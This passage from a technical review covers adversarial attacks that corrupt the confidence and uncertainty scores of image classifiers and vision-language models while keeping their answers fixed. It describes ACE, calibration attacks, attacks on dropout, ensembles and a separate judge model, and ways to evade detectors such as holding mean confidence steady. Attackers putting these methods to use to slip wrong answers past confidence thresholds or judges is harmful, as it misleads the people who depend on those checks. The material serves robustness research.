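The white-box ACE attack on EfficientNetB0 had a larger effect, raising the AURC from 69.1 to 553.3 with only one step per image. The 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were almost all wrong. EfficientNetB0 is wrong on about 22% of the images. At that error rate, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 26, and the formula for the worst ranking gives roughly 555, so the attack could hardly have made the ranking worse.

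The black-box attack might be somewhat less effective in practice than in this experiment, for two reasons. The target had the same architecture as the ten substitutes, which probably made their gradients more alike. Some steps are also too small to survive saving the image in the usual 8-bit format. After two halvings, a step of 0.005 is about a third of one colour level, which would be rounded away. Neither reason applies to the white-box result on images that take the full step.

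### A network trained to reject

Softmax confidence is a by-product of training a network to choose labels, so a score designed for rejecting inputs might hold up better. SelectiveNet, which El-Yaniv had earlier published with Yonatan Geifman, has such a score. The network has one output for the label and another, between 0 and 1, for whether to answer at all, and it learns both together by minimising

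$$\text{selective risk} + \lambda\,\big(\max(0,\; c - \text{coverage})\big)^2$$

with $c$ the share of inputs that the designer wants it to answer. (A further output, which classifies every input, keeps the network from learning only from the easy ones.) The penalty stops the network from reaching a low error rate by refusing nearly everything.

ACE raised SelectiveNet's error rate on accepted inputs from 0.67% to 8.29% when the underlying network was VGG16, an older image classifier.

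The attack did more harm when it followed the gradient of the softmax confidence than when it followed the gradient of the rejection score, even though the rejection score decides which inputs get through. A likely explanation is that the rejection score applies to the image as a whole, not to a particular label. If the network misclassifies a dog as a cat, one way to make the image look safe to answer is to make it look more like a dog, but this tends to flip the label, which forces ACE to halve its step. Raising the softmax probability of "cat" instead pushes the image deeper into the region where the label stays "cat". Because both outputs are computed from the same internal features, this will often make the image look safer to answer too. If that is right, keeping the rejection score secret would protect little, because an attacker could use the softmax output instead.

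### When a larger step does less harm

Galil and El-Yaniv found that larger steps sometimes did less harm, even though a larger perturbation budget can't reduce the worst possible damage. Any change that fits within a small budget also fits within a large one.

The halving rule alone can produce this result. Suppose a correct prediction keeps its label for steps up to 0.003. An attacker who starts at 0.0028 uses the full step. One who starts at 0.005 flips the label, halves the step to 0.0025 and stops there, which changes the input less and lowers confidence less.

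A single step can also overshoot. The gradient describes how confidence changes only near the original image, so a long step meant to raise confidence may pass the point where it is highest, after which it falls again. When the gradient comes from a substitute model, its direction is only approximately right, and a longer step can make the mismatch worse.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) discusses the same pattern in ordinary attacks on labels. A tighter limit cannot increase the true worst-case risk, but an attack with finite computing power may still score better under it, because the limit changes the space the attack searches. A dip in ACE's results at a larger budget is therefore due to ACE's search rather than to robustness in the network. An attack that takes many small steps and keeps the best of them should be much less prone to such dips.

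### Iterative successors

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, built such an attack for models that answer questions about pictures in words. Their PGD search can pass through images that change the reply, but it keeps the image that moves confidence furthest in the harmful direction while preserving the reply. After that image is saved as an 8-bit file, the model must still reproduce its original answer character for character. They excluded from the results the 41 of 12,000 items that failed this check.

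The experiments covered four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, three sets of questions and seven confidence scores. One score is the probability of the words in the answer. Others come from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. Another measures how stable the answer is when the activations change slightly. The main measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones is AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Before the attack, the median AUROC over the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 for each of the twelve pairings of a model with a question set. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower for all of them. Of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set, 83 ended below 0.5, worse than random.

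AURC rose from 0.30 to 0.80 on average. This is not directly comparable with the 0.553 for EfficientNetB0, because the worst possible AURC differs between the two experiments. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a random ranking has an AURC of 0.5 and the worst possible ranking about 0.85. Relative to what was possible, the two attacks did similar damage. The newer attack had a budget of 8/255, about six times ACE's 0.005, and a minority of its images are visibly altered on close inspection.

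The combination that stayed above chance, at 0.52, shows what can stop an attack of this kind. It pairs the model Molmo2-4B with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, and its score is a probe that also takes the answer into account. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the AUROC after an attack into two parts:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

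where $w$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are the same string, $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC within those pairs and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the AUROC within the rest. With yes-or-no questions about half the pairs share an answer. To reverse such a pair, the attacker has to push the two scores past each other, which is impossible if the ranges that the attack can reach do not overlap. For this probe on Molmo2-4B, only 36% of same-answer pairs overlapped. For the hardest score to break on another model, InternVL3.5-2B, 99.8% did on the same questions, and its AUROC fell to 0.002. The exception is a thin one, since the confidence interval around 0.52 includes chance.

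Keeping the answer fixed means keeping only the most probable word at each position, which leaves the other probabilities free to move. To test how much the attack depends on this freedom, Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated it on the two main probes with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, at every position of the answer. With a limit of 0.2, 62% of the effect remained for one probe and 69% for the other. A limit of 0.05 cut the first probe's figure to 36%, and only four of the twelve pairings stayed below chance, including all three with the model Gemma-3-12B. Some of the damage therefore depends on changes in the other probabilities, and for most models a good deal of it does. There is no equivalent test for an ordinary classifier that reports softmax confidence, because its confidence is itself one of those probabilities.

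The attack was less successful on long answers. When answers were dozens of words long, the probes on two of the four models kept an AUROC of about 0.6, and none of the properties that Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined predicted which two. On all four models, the probability of the words in the answer was still a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

They also simulated a system that accepts an answer only when a combined confidence score passes a threshold. They set the threshold to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures and kept it there during the attacks. An attack computed against a different score, the word probabilities, made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, the accepted answers were less accurate than all answers taken together in 8 of 12 cases, so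 accepting every answer would have given better accuracy. When the attack targeted the combined score directly, this happened in all 12.

Other work has improved on the half of ACE that lowers confidence in right predictions. In *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) introduce two ways of lowering confidence without changing the label. One creates a near tie between two classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads the probability over all of them. Their attack beat the previous best in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and architecture, often by a wide margin. ACE's single step is therefore probably far from the strongest available attack on right predictions, at least on networks less fragile than EfficientNetB0.

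Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, studied ranking under attacks that can flip labels, so their benchmark does not replicate ACE. But it does give a reason to test ranking separately, because several training methods that made labels harder to flip also worsened the uncertainty ranking. Judged by accuracy alone, those methods would have looked like improvements.

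### Does the attacker have to know which answers are wrong?

The main objection to ACE as a practical threat is that it needs the true labels, which Ledda and colleagues call crucial to the attack. Few attackers would have the correct label for every image in a large collection. In a small attack this is often not a problem, because people usually know what their own pictures show. Someone who submits a photograph of binoculars, for example, knows that a prediction of "tank" is wrong.

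Galil and El-Yaniv propose using a second accurate model in place of the true labels. The attacker would raise the target's confidence wherever the two models disagree and lower it wherever they agree. How well this works depends less on the second model's accuracy than on whether it makes the same mistakes as the target, and even a very accurate model would be useless if it shared all of them. Suppose the target is wrong on 220 of 1,000 images, and the second model disagrees with it on 140 of those and on 60 of the 780 that the target gets right. The attacker then raises confidence on 200 images, of which 70% are wrong, and lowers it on 800, of which 10% are wrong. If the attack ranks the 200 above the 800, AURC is about 0.41. It could reach 0.55 with the true labels, and a random ranking would give 0.22.

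Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that uses no second model. The attacker treats high confidence on the unaltered image as a sign that the answer is right, then lowers the high scores and raises the low ones. They tested this attack on two probes, for which they had separate data to define "high" and "low". AUROC fell below chance in all 24 cases, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

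As long as higher scores go with more right answers, the most an attacker without labels can do is reverse the ranking, which changes an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20. One probe on InternVL3.5-2B had an AUROC of 0.804 on POPE. The attack without labels lowered it to 0.262, fairly close to the 0.196 of an exact reversal, while the attack with labels lowered it to zero. ACE's headline figures assume an attacker who knows every answer, so they overstate the damage possible without labels, but an attacker who knows none can still make confidence actively misleading. The attack without labels also works better when a model's confidence is informative, and these are the models people have most reason to rely on.

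Galil and El-Yaniv's other reply concerned attackers who care only about particular labels. An attacker who wants every scan labelled "healthy" to pass without review can raise the confidence of every such prediction. This lets through the predictions that a threshold was holding back, which should contain more errors than average, though it won't reverse the whole ranking.

### How much access the attacker needs

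The two main studies differ on how much access to the model an attacker needs. ACE did severe damage even when the attack was built on substitute models, whereas the perturbations of Khanmohammadi and colleagues transferred poorly from one model to another. The set-ups differ enough to explain this. For ACE, Galil and El-Yaniv averaged over ten networks of the same design as the target, and could check each attempt against the target's label. The newer attack fits each picture to a single model, and the four models differ in architecture and size. Attacks built on an ensemble of substitutes might also transfer better between vision-language models.

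Khanmohammadi and colleagues also had a second, independently trained model judge whether each answer was right. Averaged over twelve pairs of models, this judge had an AUROC of 0.655 on unaltered pictures and 0.571 on pictures made to attack only the first model. An attacker who could see the judge's accept-or-reject decisions did no better (0.601). An attacker with access to its numerical scores lowered the AUROC to 0.480, just below chance, and one with access to its gradients lowered it to 0.287. In this experiment, the judge was useful as long as the attacker could not see its scores, though it was weak even on unaltered pictures.

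## Experiments on calibration: separating stated confidence from accuracy

A system that accepts every prediction whose confidence is above a fixed threshold depends on the confidence values as well as their order. Obadinma and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move those values away from the accuracy without changing any labels. Ledda and colleagues had already described overconfidence and underconfidence attacks in 2023, but had built only the overconfidence attack.

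### How the four attacks search

All four attacks use one of two losses. The underconfidence loss is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, and the overconfidence loss is the total probability of the other classes. The maximum miscalibration attack uses the true label to select the loss. The random confidence attack draws a target confidence between $1/K$ and 1 and uses whichever loss moves the confidence towards it.

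The query-based version, adapted from Square Attack, tries up to 1,000 random patches of noise per image and stops early if the loss falls below 0.01. That threshold means a confidence above 0.99 in an overconfidence attack and a near tie between the top two classes in an underconfidence attack. Square Attack normally starts by perturbing the whole image, but Obadinma and colleagues removed that step because it tended to flip labels. The gradient-based version takes ten PGD steps.

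Both versions have an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, which lets each colour value move by up to about 13 of its 256 levels. Obadinma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them, on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (about 9,000 photographs in 101 classes) and a German benchmark of traffic signs in 43 classes. They attacked these models on 500 test images in each case, averaged the results over three training runs, and computed ECE with 15 bins.

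### What the attacks did to calibration

The query-based attacks changed ECE as follows:

| | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 | ViT, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| ECE before | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.137 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.361 | 0.396 | 0.572 | 0.426 | 0.459 |
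| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 | 0.519 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.344 | 0.399 | 0.549 | 0.364 | 0.454 |

Perturbing the images does not fully explain the damage. Obadinma and colleagues also ran the ordinary Square Attack, which tries to flip labels, on CIFAR-100. It greatly reduced accuracy but raised ECE less than the maximum miscalibration attack did at every number of iterations they tried.

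The overconfidence attack could raise ECE only to the error rate, which is about 0.12 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and it got there.

On the same network and dataset, the maximum miscalibration attack reached an ECE of 0.606, well short of its ceiling of 0.991. The published accuracy and mean confidence show that almost all of the shortfall came from the correct predictions. Let $U$ be the total underconfidence of the correct predictions and $O$ the total overconfidence of the wrong ones, both divided by the number of images. Then $U - O$ equals the accuracy minus the mean confidence, which is 0.881 − 0.502 = 0.379, and $U + O$ must be at least the ECE. Since $O$ can't exceed the error rate of 0.119, it must be between about 0.114 and 0.119, and $U$ must be just under 0.50. The wrong predictions therefore had a mean confidence of at least 0.95, close to the worst possible. The correct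 ones averaged about 0.44, far above the theoretical minimum of 0.01.

The two-way tie probably contributed more to the gap than the limit on iterations, which Obadinma and colleagues blame. They found that ECE levelled off at around 500 iterations, with little gain from running to 5,000. The attack stops when it reaches a tie, even if it has queries left. The median image took only about 42 queries, so most images never reached the limit of 1,000.

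The random confidence attack did more damage than its description implies. If the confidences on CIFAR-100 were random between 0.01 and 1, and unrelated to whether a prediction was right, the ECE would be about 0.39, but the reported value is 0.558. The attack probably overshot its targets, because the published algorithm stops only if the confidence equals the target exactly, and a search by random patches will usually jump past it. Its median number of queries, 42.7, is the same as for the underconfidence attack, which also suggests that most images reached a tie. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the stealthier attack it is meant to represent.

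### Queries, budgets and the gradient version

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the median underconfidence attack took about 43 queries and the median overconfidence attack took one. More than half the images probably had a confidence above 0.99 already, so the overconfidence attack stopped at once. The lower median is therefore weak evidence that raising confidence takes fewer queries than lowering it.

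A fairer test starts both attacks from the same confidence. Obadinma and colleagues took images with a confidence within one point of 90% and tried to move it ten points either way. On the same network, lowering it took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. Starting from 80%, the figures were 6.5 and 9.8. Raising confidence took 4.3 times as many queries as lowering it from 90%, and 1.5 times as many from 80%. In the two-class linear model, the corresponding shifts in the score differ by factors of about 3.0 and 1.5. The match is only rough, because queries don't measure distance, but it suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from the shape of the softmax function. The difference was far larger on the ViT, where lowering confidence from 90% took 20 queries and raising it took 884.

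As the attack budget increased from 0.005 to 0.25, ECE rose steeply and then levelled off. For the underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100, it was already close to its peak at the low end of this range.

The gradient-based attack was much weaker on CIFAR-100, even though it had full access to the network. Its maximum miscalibration attack raised the ResNet-50's ECE to only 0.187, and its underconfidence attack raised it to 0.213. Obadinma and colleagues think the updates that most affect confidence are also the most likely to flip the label, so the safeguards discard them, leaving only small changes. The query-based attack found far more damaging perturbations within the same budget, so the low ECE comes from a poor search rather than a robust network. On Caltech-101, the two versions did similar damage to the ResNet-50, and the gradient-based one did slightly more to the ViT.

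### Model size, training data and transfer

Larger models were not clearly safer. Under the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers had ECEs of 0.531, 0.606 and 0.539. A larger ViT had an ECE of 0.531, compared with 0.616 for the standard ViT. Larger ResNets took more queries to attack, but the increase is a small obstacle, from an average of 53 for the smallest to 81 for the largest.

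The balance of the training data had a more consistent effect. Obadinma and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the rarest class had between a tenth and a hundredth as many images as the most common. As the imbalance grew, calibration after an attack got worse. Accuracy also fell, so the experiment does not separate the effect of imbalance from that of a weaker classifier.

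An attacker without access to the target can build the perturbations on a different network. On CIFAR-100, underconfidence perturbations made for the ViT with the gradient-based method raised the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.051 to 0.196, close to the 0.213 reached by attacking the ResNet-50 directly. Those made with the query-based method raised it only to 0.104, compared with 0.540 for the direct attack, presumably because the method's patches exploit peculiarities of one network. The attack enforced the label constraint only on the ViT, so some of the ResNet-50's predicted labels may have changed, and part of the rise in ECE could come from a loss of accuracy.

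### Raising or lowering the loss

Emde and colleagues define a family of attacks that raise or lower the cross-entropy loss against either the true label or the predicted one. Raising the loss against the predicted label is an underconfidence attack, and lowering it is an overconfidence attack. The effect of changing the loss against the true label depends on whether the prediction is right.

Suppose a network classifies a dog as a cat. Raising the loss against the true label lowers the probability of "dog", and since the prediction has to stay "cat", confidence in the wrong answer tends to rise. If the network classifies the dog correctly, the same step lowers its confidence. Raising this loss is therefore a form of maximum miscalibration attack. Lowering the loss increases confidence in correct predictions and reduces it in wrong ones.

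Emde and colleagues ran all four versions for up to 100 PGD steps, stopping as soon as a step changed the predicted label. They attacked a publicly available ResNet50 on ImageNet and a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10, and measured calibration error using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Attack | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | ImageNet, ε = 3/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 3.70% | 3.06% |
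| Raise loss, true label | 47.23% | 46.92% | 18.79% |
| Lower loss, true label | 1.06% | 10.62% | 2.49% |
| Raise loss, predicted label | 25.17% | 27.84% | 11.87% |
| Lower loss, predicted label | 23.72% | 23.73% | 5.19% |

A gradient-based attack produced the rise from 3.70% to 47.23% while changing each value by at most two colour levels, less than a sixth of the limit that Obadinma and colleagues used. Keeping the predicted label fixed therefore does not by itself make gradient-based attacks weak.

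The worst-case error is probably higher than 47%. ResNet50 gets a little under a quarter of ImageNet images wrong, so if every correct prediction fell to a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one rose to 1, the error would be about 62%. The attack may not reach this level because its loss depends only on the true class's probability. When the network calls a dog a cat, the attack can reduce the probability of "dog" to zero without moving all of it to "cat". ACE avoids this problem by raising the confidence in "cat" directly.

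The overconfidence attack did much more harm here than in the experiments of Obadinma and colleagues because ResNet50 makes more mistakes on ImageNet. The figure of 23.7% is already roughly equal to the network's error rate, so the larger budget made no difference.

### When an attack improves the score

The attack that lowers the loss against the true label reduced ResNet50's calibration error from 3.70% to 1.06%, making the attacked model better calibrated than the original by this measure. The 1.06% may have a misplaced decimal point, because the same attack gives 10.62% at the slightly larger budget, while each of the other three attacks gives nearly the same result at both budgets.

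The value of 10.62% is easy to explain. Suppose the attack raises the confidence of every correct prediction to 1 and lowers that of every wrong one to 0.5, a tie between two classes. The calibration error is then half the error rate, or about 12% on ImageNet, because the wrong predictions have an accuracy of zero. Confidence would perfectly separate correct predictions from wrong ones, yet the calibration error would be three times as high as before the attack. On CIFAR-10, where the error rate is about 5%, the same reasoning gives 2.5%, close to the reported 2.49%. That is below the original 3.06%, so an attack can lower the calibration error whether or not the ImageNet figure is correct.

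An attacker can improve a classifier's calibration without knowing the true labels. In the experiments of Obadinma and colleagues, the overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six combinations of network and dataset. For the ViT on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.043. That network had been underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935. The attack raised its mean confidence to 0.974, which exceeded the accuracy by less than the original shortfall.

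A made-up example shows how an attack can do harm while improving expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model makes 800 predictions at a confidence of 0.92, of which 98% are right, and 200 at 0.70, of which 75% are right. Its ECE is 0.058. A system that accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.9 accepts the first group, which includes 16 errors, and sends the second to a person for review. If an attacker raises every confidence to 0.97, ECE falls to 0.036, but the system now accepts all 1,000 predictions, including 66 errors. An operator monitoring accuracy and ECE would see unchanged accuracy and a better ECE.

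ECE improves in this example because a small error in one direction replaces a larger one in the other.

### Signed calibration error

Removing the absolute value from the ECE formula shows the direction of the error:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

A positive value means that the model is mostly underconfident and a negative value that it is mostly overconfident. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) traces the measure to work on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Without the absolute values, the sum over bins collapses to the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence, whatever bins the researcher chooses. This makes it possible to work out signed ECE from the averages that Obadinma and colleagues report for CIFAR-100:

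| Model and attack | ECE | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before | 0.052 | −0.035 |
| ResNet-50, underconfidence | 0.540 | +0.416 |
| ResNet-50, overconfidence | 0.124 | −0.115 |
| ResNet-50, maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | +0.379 |
| ViT, before | 0.064 | +0.053 |
| ViT, overconfidence | 0.043 | −0.039 |

For the ViT, the change of sign exposes what the fall in ECE hides. The network went from underconfident to overconfident.

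The gap between ECE and signed ECE is also informative. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that signed ECE can never be larger in size than ECE, and that it is smaller when the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that the two were usually very close in size, because most of the models they tested erred in one direction on nearly all predictions. After the maximum miscalibration attack, ECE is 0.606 and signed ECE is only 0.379 in size. A gap that wide would be unusual in an ordinary model and could warn of an attack.

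The two numbers together give the size of each kind of error. For two-class models, *V-ECE* (2026) proves that calibration error is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The same split works bin by bin for ECE, and signed ECE is the underconfident part minus the overconfident part, so

$$\text{underconfident part} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE} + \mathrm{sECE}}{2}, \qquad \text{overconfident part} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE} - \mathrm{sECE}}{2}$$

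For the ResNet-50 after the underconfidence attack, the underconfident part is about 0.48 and the overconfident part about 0.06. The overconfident part is surprising because the attack only lowers confidence. It implies that mean confidence ended at roughly 0.5 for wrong predictions and about 0.46 for right ones, so the attack seems to have also damaged the ranking of predictions by confidence, without using any true labels. Wrong predictions often have one strong competing class, the true one, and may therefore reach a tie near 0.5, whereas a right prediction may lose probability to several classes. The difference is small, however, and rounding in the published averages could account for some of it.

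A label-preserving attack leaves accuracy unchanged, so any change it causes in signed ECE comes entirely from mean confidence. An operator can therefore check for such attacks by tracking mean confidence, which doesn't require true labels. The underconfidence attack on the ResNet-50 would be obvious because it roughly halved mean confidence. The overconfidence attack on the ViT raised mean confidence from 0.882 to 0.974, but a change in the mix of inputs could also produce a shift that large.

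An attacker who expects a check of signed ECE can evade it by keeping mean confidence fixed. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.9, setting confidence to 1 on every wrong prediction and 0.889 on every right one leaves the mean at 0.9 and signed ECE at zero. Ordinary ECE would be 0.2 if the bins separated the two groups, and every wrong prediction would have higher confidence than every right one. Seligmann and colleagues always report both measures for this reason, but both would fail to detect an attack that set every confidence to 0.9.

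## Experiments on ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

The attacks so far have mostly targeted the confidence of a single network. With an ensemble or dropout, an operator can also check whether several predictions for the same input agree. An attacker must then mislead many networks with one perturbation, so disagreement should be harder to fake than confidence. Researchers once hoped that disagreement would even expose adversarial inputs.

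### Disagreement as an alarm

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that an adversarial image would not arise naturally. It should therefore lie away from the training data, in a region where randomly thinned versions of a network disagree. They ran each image through a dropout network $T = 50$ times and computed

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|p^{(t)}\big\|^2 - \big\|\bar{p}\big\|^2$$

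Dropout uncertainty is the variance of the predicted probabilities across repeated passes with dropout on, summed over the classes. It is zero when every pass gives the same probabilities. One detector combined it with a density estimate, which measures how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembles those of training images with the same label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.926 for telling adversarial images from normal and noisy ones.

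Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout score on its own. It detected 96% of the MNIST images that two older attacks produced, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images. They also ran their own stronger attack without trying to evade the detector, which caught 75% of the attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR. Their first attempt at evasion failed, with 60% of images still detected. It combined the classifier's logits and the detector's variance in one objective, and no single constant balanced the two.

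They then changed the objective. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the successful version attacked the expected output over the networks that dropout samples. Ledda and colleagues report a 98% success rate, but with a notably large perturbation. The size of the perturbation may explain why *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) still described density estimates and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of ten defences against white-box attacks.

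Grosse and colleagues reached a similar result in 2018 against Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that keep a distribution over functions. Their attack pushed the probability of a wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than for the original input.

These attacks changed the label, so the attacker had to move the image across the decision boundary and then make the sampled networks agree again on the other side. An attacker who keeps the existing label does not need to cross the boundary.

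Researchers still propose using uncertainty to detect attacks. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, added dropout to a classifier for landmines and other munitions. For one image, the uncertainty rose from 0.222 to 2.454 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, and to 5.614 with a budget of 0.03. The attacks did not target the uncertainty score, so the result doesn't show whether the score would still rise if the attacker knew about it. The figures are also too large to be variances of a probability, which can't exceed 0.25, so they probably describe the classifier's raw scores. The variance of raw scores can grow simply because the scores get larger, so part of the rise could reflect a more extreme prediction rather than a more doubtful one.

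### Three ways to force agreement

In their 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues compared three attacks that lower uncertainty:

- The minimum-variance attack minimises $U(x+\delta)$ directly, the same score that Feinman and colleagues used as a detector.
- The auto-target attack raises the average probability of the likeliest wrong class $c$, by minimising $-\log \bar{p}_c(x+\delta)$. It follows the approach that defeated the dropout detector.
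- The stabilising attack uses the same loss as the auto-target attack, but sets $c$ to the class the model already predicts.

To see why the choice of class matters so much, suppose three networks each give a two-class score, as in the linear classifier, with values of 2, 3 and 4 in favour of the predicted class. A perturbation shifts all three scores by the same amount.

| Shift in the scores | Scores after the shift | Mean probability of the original class | Variance of that probability |
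|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4, −3, −2 | 0.06 | 0.0018 |
| −3 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.94 | 0.0018 |
| +3 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.997 | 0.000006 |

A shift of 3 towards the predicted class cuts the variance about 300-fold. The same shift towards the wrong class makes it 20 times larger, because the networks then fall on both sides of the decision boundary. The auto-target attack would need a shift of 9 to reach a variance of 0.000006. The scores are equally far apart in every row, so the variance changes only because the softmax function flattens the difference by different amounts.

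The minimum-variance attack has a different weakness, which is that any agreement between the networks meets its objective. If three networks all give 0.6 to the same class, the variance is zero but the entropy is close to its maximum. The attack's gradient also shrinks as the predictions converge, which may be why Ledda and colleagues got better results by minimising the logarithm of the variance. The stabilising attack lowers both variance and entropy. Like other attacks that reinforce the predicted class, it also tends to leave the label unchanged.

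Ledda and colleagues ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 PGD steps and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They attacked ensembles of five ResNets, ResNets trained with dropout, and ResNets with dropout added only after training. For dropout models, the attacks used 30 random versions of the network and the evaluation used 100. The stabilising attack did best on both entropy and variance, and neither it nor the minimum-variance attack lowered accuracy.

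At 8/255 the variance was around $10^{-6}$ for the ensembles and $10^{-4}$ for the networks trained with dropout, although the two had started at similar levels. When dropout was added after training, the variance started higher, which made it harder to reduce to zero. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method tested and that dropout tended to be the most robust. The difference would matter less to a user than the hundredfold gap suggests. For the three networks in the example, a variance of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a mean confidence of about 0.987 and a variance of $10^{-6}$ to about 0.999, and most systems would accept both.

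The experiment also shows how an attack can look weaker than it is. Attack software normally saves an image as soon as it fools the classifier. In the auto-target attack, this happens just after the image crosses the decision boundary, where disagreement is greatest. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty at each stage, the uncertainty fell steadily. A detector tested only on images saved as soon as they fooled the classifier would seem to work well.

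They also attacked Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), a method that needs only one network and one pass. DUQ learns a central point, or centroid, for each class in the network's feature space. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. An attacker can therefore lower the uncertainty without changing the label by moving the image's features towards the centroid they are already closest to. An attack that changes the label also lowers the uncertainty, because it moves the features close to the centroid of a wrong class.

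Ledda and colleagues judged DUQ easier to attack than the methods that sample several predictions. Their attack on it used only ten steps of 0.001, which change a pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a third of the largest change allowed in the other tests.

### Ranking attacks on ensembles

Those three attacks lower uncertainty for every image, whereas ACE targets the ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on ensembles of ResNet50s on ImageNet with full access to every member, using the average softmax confidence as the score. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns give the AURC of a random ranking and of the worst possible ranking, both calculated from each model's accuracy.

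| Networks | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228 | 565 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 222 | 556 |

At a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of one colour level, the single network's confidence ranking is already worse than random. The ten-network ensemble's AURC is half the single network's, and its confidence still helps a user choose which answers to check. This is probably because part of each network's gradient is specific to that network. These parts tend to cancel when the gradients are averaged, so the shared perturbation affects each network less than one made for it alone would.

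At 0.005 the ensemble's advantage has almost gone. The single network is at 95% of its worst possible AURC, and the ten-network ensemble is at 92% of its own. More than half of the remaining 45-point gap comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy, which lowers the worst value an attacker can reach. The ensemble did withstand larger changes before its labels flipped. After all the halvings, the average step was 0.0033 for ten networks and 0.0022 for one.

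The black-box attack did much more damage when the attacker's substitute models shared the ensemble's design. Against an ensemble of five ResNet50s, a budget of 0.005 raised AURC from 63.8 to 279.1 when the substitutes were other ResNet50s. With EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG as substitutes, AURC rose only to 182.1, which is better than random. A single ResNet50 had reached 436.9 when attacked with ResNet50 substitutes. The ensemble thus kept a useful ranking when the attacker didn't know its design, at a budget that ruined the ranking in the white-box test.

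### Dropout through the back door

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked dropout in two ways. The direct attack followed the gradient of the score the system used, which was the entropy over all the dropout passes. The indirect attack switched dropout off and followed the gradient of the softmax confidence from a single pass. For both attacks, they measured the damage to the entropy score.

The indirect attack usually did more harm. For MobileNetV2 with 30 passes and a budget of 0.005, it raised AURC from about 94 to 622.9, compared with 587.6 for the direct attack. For VGG16 with 30 passes, AURC reached 502.9 under the indirect attack and 433.9 under the direct one. The direct attack did more harm for VGG16 with ten passes (521.2 versus 408.0), and slightly more at the smallest budget.

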